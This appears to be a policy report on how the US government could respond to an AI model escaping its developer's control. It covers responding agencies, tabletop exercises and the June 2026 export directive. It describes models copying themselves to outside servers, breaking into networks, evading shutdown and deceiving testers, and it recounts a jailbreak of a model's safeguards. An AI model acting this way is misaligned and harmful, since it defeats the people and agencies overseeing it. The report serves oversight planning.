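People who spend every day with a company tend to adopt its point of view, and may hope for a job there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this objection to private evaluators. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke its access. The November reports weaken part of this objection, since a fully captured evaluator would probably not have disputed the early-warning threshold or revealed how much evidence was missing, but they don't resolve the point about authority.

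Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside large banks, but examiners have more authority. They can demand a bank's records and force it to change its practices, although they keep most of their findings confidential. METR can publish its conclusions but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

Bank examiners can also be captured by the banks they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision, and he found its examiners too deferential to the banks. Federal law already made senior examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they had recently supervised. Nuclear regulators rotate resident inspectors after at most seven years at one plant. AI liaisons would need a much shorter limit, perhaps a year, because frontier companies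 pay so much more than the government. They should also report to a manager outside the company who has the technical knowledge to challenge them.

### Secrecy, foreign staff and trade secrets

Secrecy could shut out the scientists best able to correct a mistake. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. University researchers might have helped, but they could not see it. Classification would be harder to challenge than a company's redactions, because an outsider who published the material could face prosecution. The best response is to classify very little, mainly foreign intelligence and weapons details, and to require a public summary of the rest. METR's practice of describing what it had to leave out is a good model for officials.

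Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get an American clearance. British vetting depends more on how long a person has lived in the country. If officials spoke only to cleared staff, they could miss the engineer who understands the problem best. A liaison should therefore be free to talk to anyone, and only the few people who receive intelligence should need clearances. A cleared security chief could still know about a threat but be unable to explain it to the uncleared engineer who has to fix it. Intelligence agencies often handle this by including an unclassified section in a report, which the recipient can pass on. This works when the instruction makes sense without the secret, as "replace these passwords tonight" does.

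Companies also fear for their trade secrets, especially if the same officials visit several competitors. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and the public records law exempts such secrets from release. Neither rule protects against foreign hackers, who stole records on 21.5 million people, including the background files of clearance applicants, from the government's personnel office in a breach discovered in 2015. It would be safer to keep sensitive material at the companies. The private evaluators already work on company premises with company equipment, and a liaison could do the same, sending out only warnings and short reports.

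Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That would buy far more expertise than CAISI can afford, but Accenture would have a commercial interest in good relations with AI companies. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

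## Which part of the US government would run the response?

A 2016 presidential directive divides the federal response to a cyberattack on an American company among three agencies. The FBI investigates and tries to identify the attackers. CISA helps the victim find and close the attackers' way in, and warns others who may be exposed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence combines what the intelligence agencies know. In a serious attack, the three form a joint coordination group, and policy disputes go to the National Security Council, where the president's senior security officials meet.

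An AI agent that broke into another company's network would fit this arrangement fairly well. The directive covers events that endanger computers and the information on them, whether or not the attacker is human. CISA could help the victim as it would after any break-in. The FBI might have nobody to arrest, but it could get a warrant for the servers the agent was using.

None of the three agencies is responsible for the model itself. Someone has to work out what it can do, whether it has left copies elsewhere and how it might react to an attempt to shut it down. The FBI and the intelligence agencies have decades of files on the main groups of human hackers, but the people who know most about a model work for its developer. The officials who know most work at CAISI, which has no emergency role.

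| Body | What it could do now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Bring the cabinet secretaries together and put options to the president | Staff to run an operation |
| CISA | Help victims and warn infrastructure operators | Authority over AI developers |
| CAISI | Explain how a model behaves, and reach the developers' technical staff | An emergency role, and power to give orders |
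| FBI | Investigate, and seize servers with a warrant | A human suspect, in most versions of the problem |
| Energy Department | Help protect the power grid, and lend scientists and supercomputers from its national laboratories | An AI counterpart to the emergency teams it keeps for nuclear devices |
| Defense Department | Defend military networks and act against servers abroad | A role at home, unless civilian authorities ask for help |
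| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Coordinate aid to states if power, water or hospitals fail | Any part in stopping the cause |

In practice, the lead agency would depend on which systems the AI had reached. Suppose a model copies itself from its developer's machines to a server in Ohio, which it has rented through the developer's own account. It has not broken into any outside network, and it is not obvious that anyone has committed a crime, so neither CISA nor the FBI has a clear reason to take charge. Both would have a reason if the copy then broke into a hospital's network. If it moved to a server in Frankfurt, the State Department and German police would become involved, and perhaps the military's Cyber Command. If it shut down a water plant, the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the water sector, would join the response, along with the state's emergency managers.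 The lead could change several times in a weekend, and the same few engineers would have to brief each new agency.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force that might eventually settle which part of the government would run the response. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use five days earlier. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries among the other members. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for.

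*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The deadline is counted from that date, so the answer is due in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability". These are planning tasks, so the 2016 arrangements would still apply if a model escaped before February.

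As part of the task force's work, Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But participants in its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

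Sending the warnings to a Pentagon official is an odd choice, because CISA and the FBI would have to do most of the domestic work. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from public discussion of the group, which decides who acts when a model escapes. Experts told him that this could make it harder for CISA to work with infrastructure operators. CISA does still advise AI companies on containing their models. In October it and the National Security Agency led the writing of voluntary guidance on securing sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on the subject.

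### What the AI Action Plan promised

The administration had already promised some of the groundwork in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A short passage on incident response aimed to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems failed. It assigned CAISI to work with industry to bring AI into the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams, including "fly-away kits", the packed gear that responders take to a victim's site.

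The plan also directed CISA to revise its response playbooks, the step-by-step procedures that civilian federal agencies follow when someone gets into their networks. The revised playbooks would require an agency's head of information security to consult its head of AI, and CAISI where appropriate. The plan separately called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up the AI-ISAC with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office, so that operators of critical infrastructure could share "AI-security threat information" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive).

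Progress since then has been slow, as far as outsiders can tell. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that government and industry were still discussing the AI-ISAC and did not want to duplicate what private companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). More than 16 months after the plan, there is still no public sign of a launch and no clear public record of revised playbooks.

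CAISI's task is the hardest to check, because the plan did not say what CAISI should produce or by when. CAISI leads a group called TRAINS, which brings agencies together to test AI models for national security risks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that the group had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It would help in an emergency that these people already know one another, but the group exists for research and testing, and none of its members has agreed to be on call.

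Judged by the five questions, the Action Plan does better than many think-tank reports on the question of who should act, since it names an office for each task. It gives no trigger, deadline, budget or new legal power. Its playbooks apply only to federal agencies' own networks, so they would help the Treasury if an AI agent got into its computers, but would not cover what to do about the company the agent came from.

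### How an information sharing center works

An information sharing and analysis center is usually a nonprofit that companies in one industry join to warn one another about attacks. The government began to encourage them in 1998, and banks, hospitals, water utilities and other industries now have their own. If a bank receives an email with a malicious attachment, for example, it sends the center the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. Analysts remove the bank's name, check whether other members have seen the same thing and send out an alert. The other banks load the address and fingerprint into their filters, often automatically, which blocks the attack.

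The better centers do more than pass on messages. In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security, Senate Democrats described the Multi-State center, which serves state and local governments, as a source of round-the-clock monitoring, threat intelligence and coordinated response. It has since lost its federal funding, as CIS's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) recounts. (CIS, the Center for Internet Security, is the nonprofit that runs it.)

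Companies share information more readily when the law protects them from lawsuits for doing so, and that protection has become unreliable. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the council it used to discuss threats with infrastructure companies, and that in September Congress let the liability protections in a 2015 information-sharing law lapse.

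The department created a replacement council 15 months later but without the old one's liability protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Congress revived the 2015 law for short periods, and it was close to expiring again in mid-November 2026. That week the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to Reuters reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

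Even a well-funded AI-ISAC with firm legal protection might not help much against a misbehaving model. Sharing centers work best on attacks that look the same everywhere, because evidence from one victim helps protect the others. An AI agent can write new code for each target and use passwords it has found along the way, so evidence from one victim may do little to help the next. The most useful information would be why the agent behaved as it did, which involves the details companies guard most closely: how the developer trained it, what task it had, and which flaw in the test environment let it out.

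Anonymity would also be harder to keep for AI developers. A report attributed to "a member" could come from any of hundreds of banks, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their engineers could probably guess whose training run had gone wrong. Developers are also in a different legal position, because a bank that reports an attack is the victim, while a developer that reports its own model may be confessing to having caused one. The 2015 law would probably cover a report of an escaped agent's internet addresses, but perhaps not a report that a model had deceived its testers without touching anyone else's network.

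A center could still have helped in the summer. If Hugging Face had circulated the internet addresses its intruder used, OpenAI might have recognised one and connected the attack to its own tests sooner. But agents that route their traffic through rented machines would be harder to trace.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, the technology industry's information-sharing center (IT-ISAC) argues against building anything new. The argument is persuasive for attacks on banks by criminals using AI, since the banks' center already has the members and their trust. A model that has gone wrong inside a developer calls for something smaller, such as a direct line between the frontier developers, CAISI and CISA, with a promise that nobody will use a timely warning as evidence in court.

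### Candidates for the lead

Think tanks have proposed at least three bodies to lead the response. Wasil and colleagues wanted a preparedness office in the White House, close enough to the president to call in any agency. They modelled it on the pandemic office that Congress created by law after Covid-19. The risk is that an administration could neglect such an office, as the Trump administration did when it left the pandemic office almost empty in 2025.

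CNAS preferred that CAISI lead the response, supported by a standing working group. This would put people who understand AI models in charge, which matters most in the first hours. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also has experience with round-the-clock warnings through the National Weather Service. But CAISI is small, and it relies on companies agreeing to show it unreleased models. Its officials would have to give the White House bad news about the same companies whose goodwill they need.

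The third candidate is CISA. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls on the government to add AI to its list of critical infrastructure, alongside energy, finance and water, and to make CISA the lead agency. A lead agency assesses its sector's risks, shares information and supports the response to incidents. The designation would therefore establish which agency to contact in an incident, but it would not let CISA give a developer orders. The proposal aims mainly to protect models and data centers from attackers, but in a loss of control the danger would come from inside the data center. CISA would also take on this new industry after losing roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

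The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance in the United States and Europe, focuses more on procedure than on which office should lead. It argues that "reporting is not response". It works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how existing AI laws would hold up in a national security crisis, and it has published a call for federal playbooks that builds on the Action Plan. This is probably the cheapest approach, and it doesn't require Congress to act. A playbook can specify who acts and what triggers the action, but it can't give agencies legal powers or overnight staff they lack. Some steps would also be impossible to carry out. The Future Society points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, so agencies could not follow an instruction to find every copy of a model.

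Of the five questions, all these proposals best answer who would act. Only CNAS gives a budget, and none specifies the event that would put its chosen lead in charge. A president could assign roles and define the trigger in a directive like the one from 2016. It might put CAISI in charge of the model, CISA in charge of helping victims and the FBI in charge of gathering evidence, under a named official at the National Security Council with the authority to settle disputes. The trigger could be an agent operating outside its developer's control, whether or not it had harmed anyone. Whether any of these officials could order a developer to switch off a model is a separate legal question.

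### RAND's robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players took the parts of cabinet members and other senior officials on the National Security Council's principals committee. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The exercises all used a scenario called Robot Insurgency, part of the Day After AGI series, and ran over two months starting in spring 2025. Each took two hours and needed no preparation.

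Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four groups, including seven who had held top posts, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials, and nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. RAND invited current officials from the defence, state, Treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include the Department of Homeland Security, which contains both CISA and FEMA.

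In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, disrupted the rest of the country and struck other countries. Nobody knows who is behind it, but the players have to advise the president on a response.

The players could not agree on a response without knowing the culprit, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

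The players did find some steps worth taking whoever was responsible. These were to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, to isolate data centers the attacker might have compromised, and to plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack, that no one controls them, and that they are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

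All four groups now wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All of them wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable machines, but the players doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers most of the economy. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network too, which would make even a good plan hard to communicate.

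Players disagreed most sharply about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help, if necessary by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed the question agreed only that the government needed a message for the public.

Smith and colleagues drew up a list of what the players wished they had. It included:

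- a way to shut down particular machines, worked out beforehand with the companies that make and run them
- a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model and trace where it came from, possibly in partnership with AI companies
- backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and communications that did not depend on compromised networks
- a private channel to China, opened before any crisis, for talking about rogue AI
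- a response plan, with rules of engagement for an opponent that is not human.

The analysis team fills the gap in the 2016 directive almost exactly. The players were unsure whether it should be part of the government, since most of the experts work for AI companies. One possible model is the Energy Department's nuclear emergency teams, which draw on scientists who spend most of their time on other work at the national laboratories. AI companies could lend engineers on similar terms, with conflict-of-interest agreements signed in advance. Engineers from the developer that lost control would be the most useful members of the team, but also the least independent.

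### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the institute ran at a symposium on emerging technology in Washington on 8 April 2025. It began earlier in a crisis than RAND's, with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI company might have lost control of a model. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. Participants played US government bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's.

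The teams argued over how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system and where the legal limits lay. The institute does not report what they decided, so the exercise is better evidence of confusion than of any particular solution. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat. The institute held a second exercise in June 2025.

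### What an exercise can prove

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing what is missing. When experienced officials ask for a list of systems to unplug and nobody can produce one, that is evidence that the list doesn't exist or that the people who need it don't have it. The evidence is stronger when this happens in all four runs.

The exercises provide no evidence about how likely a robot insurgency is. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control partly because people often describe the potential damage as very large. The scenario also shaped the findings. Players were not told the attacker's identity in the first turn, so they unsurprisingly wanted better ways to identify attackers. If the developer had admitted responsibility on the first day, they might have wanted something else, such as the power to enter the developer's offices.

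The players asked for a way to counterattack the agents, but their request does not show that one is possible. A counterattack might fail against software with thousands of copies, or do more damage than the agents. RAND plans a better test, which is to give players some of the missing tools in later runs and see whether they help. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so differences between the groups could come from the script or from the people.

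RAND's exercise began with the principals committee already in session and the disaster under way, so no one had to take the first call from an engineer, decide whether it was serious or find out whose job it was. Confusion over leadership would do the most harm at that early stage. A more useful exercise for testing it would put duty officers from CAISI, CISA and the FBI in a room with a security manager from an AI company at two in the morning, and measure how long they took to agree on who was in charge. CISA has done something like this for ordinary attacks. In 2024 it held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies, then wrote a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents.

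### The companies' own "day after"

AI companies are also planning for a catastrophe, but mostly for its political aftermath. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect the event to be a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planning includes worst-case scenarios but concentrates on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to influence the resulting laws.

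OpenAI told Axios that its teams run preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. The company is also working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

It is reasonable for a company to prepare for the politics of a disaster, and lawmakers who understand the technology would write better laws, but the planning Curi describes leaves out the officials who would have to respond. The companies have the model, the logs and the engineers, while the agencies have the warrants and the contacts at power and water companies. If each side rehearses alone, they will discover the gaps between their plans only in a real emergency.

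## Can the US government order an AI model switched off?

Congress has never passed a law specifically to let officials shut down an AI model that people can no longer control. But in June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led a company to take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. The department relied on export rules, which it normally uses to control things like advanced chips. The episode is the best evidence so far of what the government could do with its existing powers, but it is an imperfect guide to loss of control because officials feared hackers rather than the models themselves, and the company complied at once.

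### Proposals for a power to halt AI

The 48-hour halt that Wasil and colleagues recommended is one such proposal. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, made a broader one to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he wanted the technical, institutional and legal capacity for an "off-switch", so that countries could agree to stop developing more advanced AI and enforce the agreement. He conceded that the political will did not exist yet.

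In an essay in early June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued more narrowly that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors find that it presents unacceptable risks (quoted by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

An order against deployment would stop customers from using a model, and an order against training would stop the computation still producing it. In a loss of control, the government might also need to stop the company's own staff from running the model. A power that covered only deployment would not have applied to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and neither would Ortega's reporting regime.

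### Laws that might already serve

In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed the statutes that a president could use to track and license frontier AI without new legislation. The institute deliberately included far-fetched candidates, and still concluded that existing law could not support a complete system. Several of the statutes could serve as a partial emergency off switch, although the survey was not looking for one.

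The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government push companies to make things. Title I lets the president require companies to fulfil government contracts before other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, agencies used the power over contracts to speed up the production of masks and ventilators. A president could try to use Title I to restrict AI development instead, by allocating scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or by ordering a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The institute thought this unlikely, since it would be far more aggressive than any earlier use, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

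Another part of the act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits for carrying them out. Developers could use such an agreement to pause training together, which is probably the act's most practical use if they are all alarmed at the same time. The agreement would not bind a company that refused to join. Any plan based on the act also depends on Congress renewing it.

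Export controls work faster. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to at least some countries. Software and data can be on the list, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 about sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

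Export rules may not cover a model that misbehaves inside an American company, because an export needs a foreign recipient. The rules also generally exempt published software, so they do little about a model that anyone can download. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could argue that a ban violated its freedom of speech, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. The institute thought that argument might be weaker for weights, which instruct a computer but mean nothing to a human reader.

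The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, but only after declaring a national emergency that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. If a developer lost control of a model in a Californian data centre, the emergency would be domestic. The act also exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights. Declaring an emergency gives a US president only the powers that Congress has already written into statutes, whereas British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act.

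Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to switch off an AI model. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or take over devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Most computers and data centres arguably emit the kind of radiation the section covers, but the government would have to persuade a judge that a data centre can be a navigational aid. The institute found that no president had ever used the section.

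The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has made companies delete models in settlements over illegally collected data. But it acts by bringing cases against individual companies, which is much too slow for an emergency.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system giving the government early access to powerful models. He had postponed signing an earlier version in May because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while the signed order allows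 up to 30. Some industry officials wanted 14 days.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model that was mediocre at hacking but regularly resisted shutdown would therefore not be covered.

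The order also provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This prevents the voluntary system from becoming compulsory, but it does not ban licensing altogether, and a later clause leaves every agency's other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

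Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified weaknesses in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the report, and accounts differ about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also claimed that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

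On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying the company would need a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign employees. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

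Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

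On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

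Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The company had been working with the government before June, but much of what it promised was the kind of cooperation that the executive order had left voluntary, and it made these promises while its best products were offline.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

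OpenAI never received a public order, but it too held back a model. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while officials assessed security concerns. OpenAI gave the model to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It made the model generally available on 9 July, a day after news that the administration had approved the release.

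Whether this was voluntary is debatable. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. That seems right, since a company that has seen the alternative is likely to agree to a polite request. An informal request is quick and easy to reverse, which is useful in an emergency. But no reasons are published, and the company has nothing to appeal.

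### Would the directive have worked on a model out of control?

The letter restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to shut them down. If the company had been able to verify users' nationality, Americans would have kept using Fable 5 throughout. The letter also did not require Anthropic to stop running the models internally with American staff or training their successors.

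A loss of control inside an American developer might involve no foreigners, in which case an export order would have nothing to restrict. An order could even make matters worse, since Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights might bar some of the foreign researchers the company needs to fix the problem. If the model had copied itself to a server in Frankfurt, its weights would have left the country, but a licence requirement binds the exporter and would not affect the copy.

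The directive also worked because Anthropic ran the models as a service, so it could cut off every customer itself, and it was willing to do so. No developer can do that for a model that is evading its controls.

One of Anthropic's main arguments against the order would also not apply to a loss of control. Anthropic said that Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they could not get from other public models. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of misuse, because a hacker cut off from one model can switch to another. But if five models all tend to escape, each one is a separate danger, so the existence of the other four does not justify leaving one running.

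### Is answering a prompt an export?

People use Fable 5 by sending prompts and receiving answers over the internet, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Lutnick's letter therefore depended on the idea that Anthropic exports its model whenever the model answers a person in Paris or a French engineer in San Francisco.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that treating access to a model as an export stretches the rules considerably. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules apply only when someone releases technology or source code to them. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. By the same logic, a customer who never sees a model's weights, design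 or code has not received its technology.

The government would probably reply that a rival could use the answers for distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of answers from a better one. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it can hardly say that answers contain nothing of value. But the export rules on release within the United States do not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make an answer an export.

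Rozenshtein also suggested that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary for developing controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for certain hacking tools. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

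The two provisions that Lutnick cited raised further doubts. One concerns uses by the military intelligence services of a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked about both provisions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Their twelve questions included whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires for emerging technology, and whether other models had the same capability.

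Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He also mentioned a reason for doubt. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Lawmakers would probably not have needed this bill if existing rules covered such use.

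No court has settled the question. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its software on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so a judge may never have to rule on it.

In an emergency, doubts about the law might not matter at first, because most companies would switch off their models and challenge the order later. But a developer convinced that its model was safe could ask a judge to suspend the order, and officials would have to defend a weak legal theory while the model kept running.

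### Reasons and favouritism

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the June directive was none of these. After the government lifted the order, Anthropic called for laws that would apply equally to all frontier developers. This was partly self-interest, since equal rules would have restricted its competitors too. But a company that had just lost its main product for 18 days could easily have opposed the power altogether.

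Equal treatment needs a standard, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two. Under an incremental test, officials would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do something that existing tools could not. Under a capability test, they would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even a common one. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, sees the appeal of the capability test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The capability test is also easier for an agency to apply. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so officials could restrict almost any of them. CAISI already tests models, but Hoefer objects that no published standard connects its findings to consequences.

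Anthropic has begun to draft part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use those scores as a trigger in misuse cases. For loss of control, it would need a different measure, such as whether the developer could still stop the model.

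The fear that officials will use the power politically comes partly from the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a decision Anthropic was still fighting in court when the letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This left people unsure whether the government was targeting Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

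There is some evidence on the other side, though it does not settle the motive. The government also held back GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concern was not only about Anthropic, and Lutnick lifted the controls after the company fixed the specific problem. More importantly, outsiders could not judge the decision because the letter contained no technical findings. A legal duty to give written reasons, even in a classified annex that a judge could read, would have taken the government very little time to meet.

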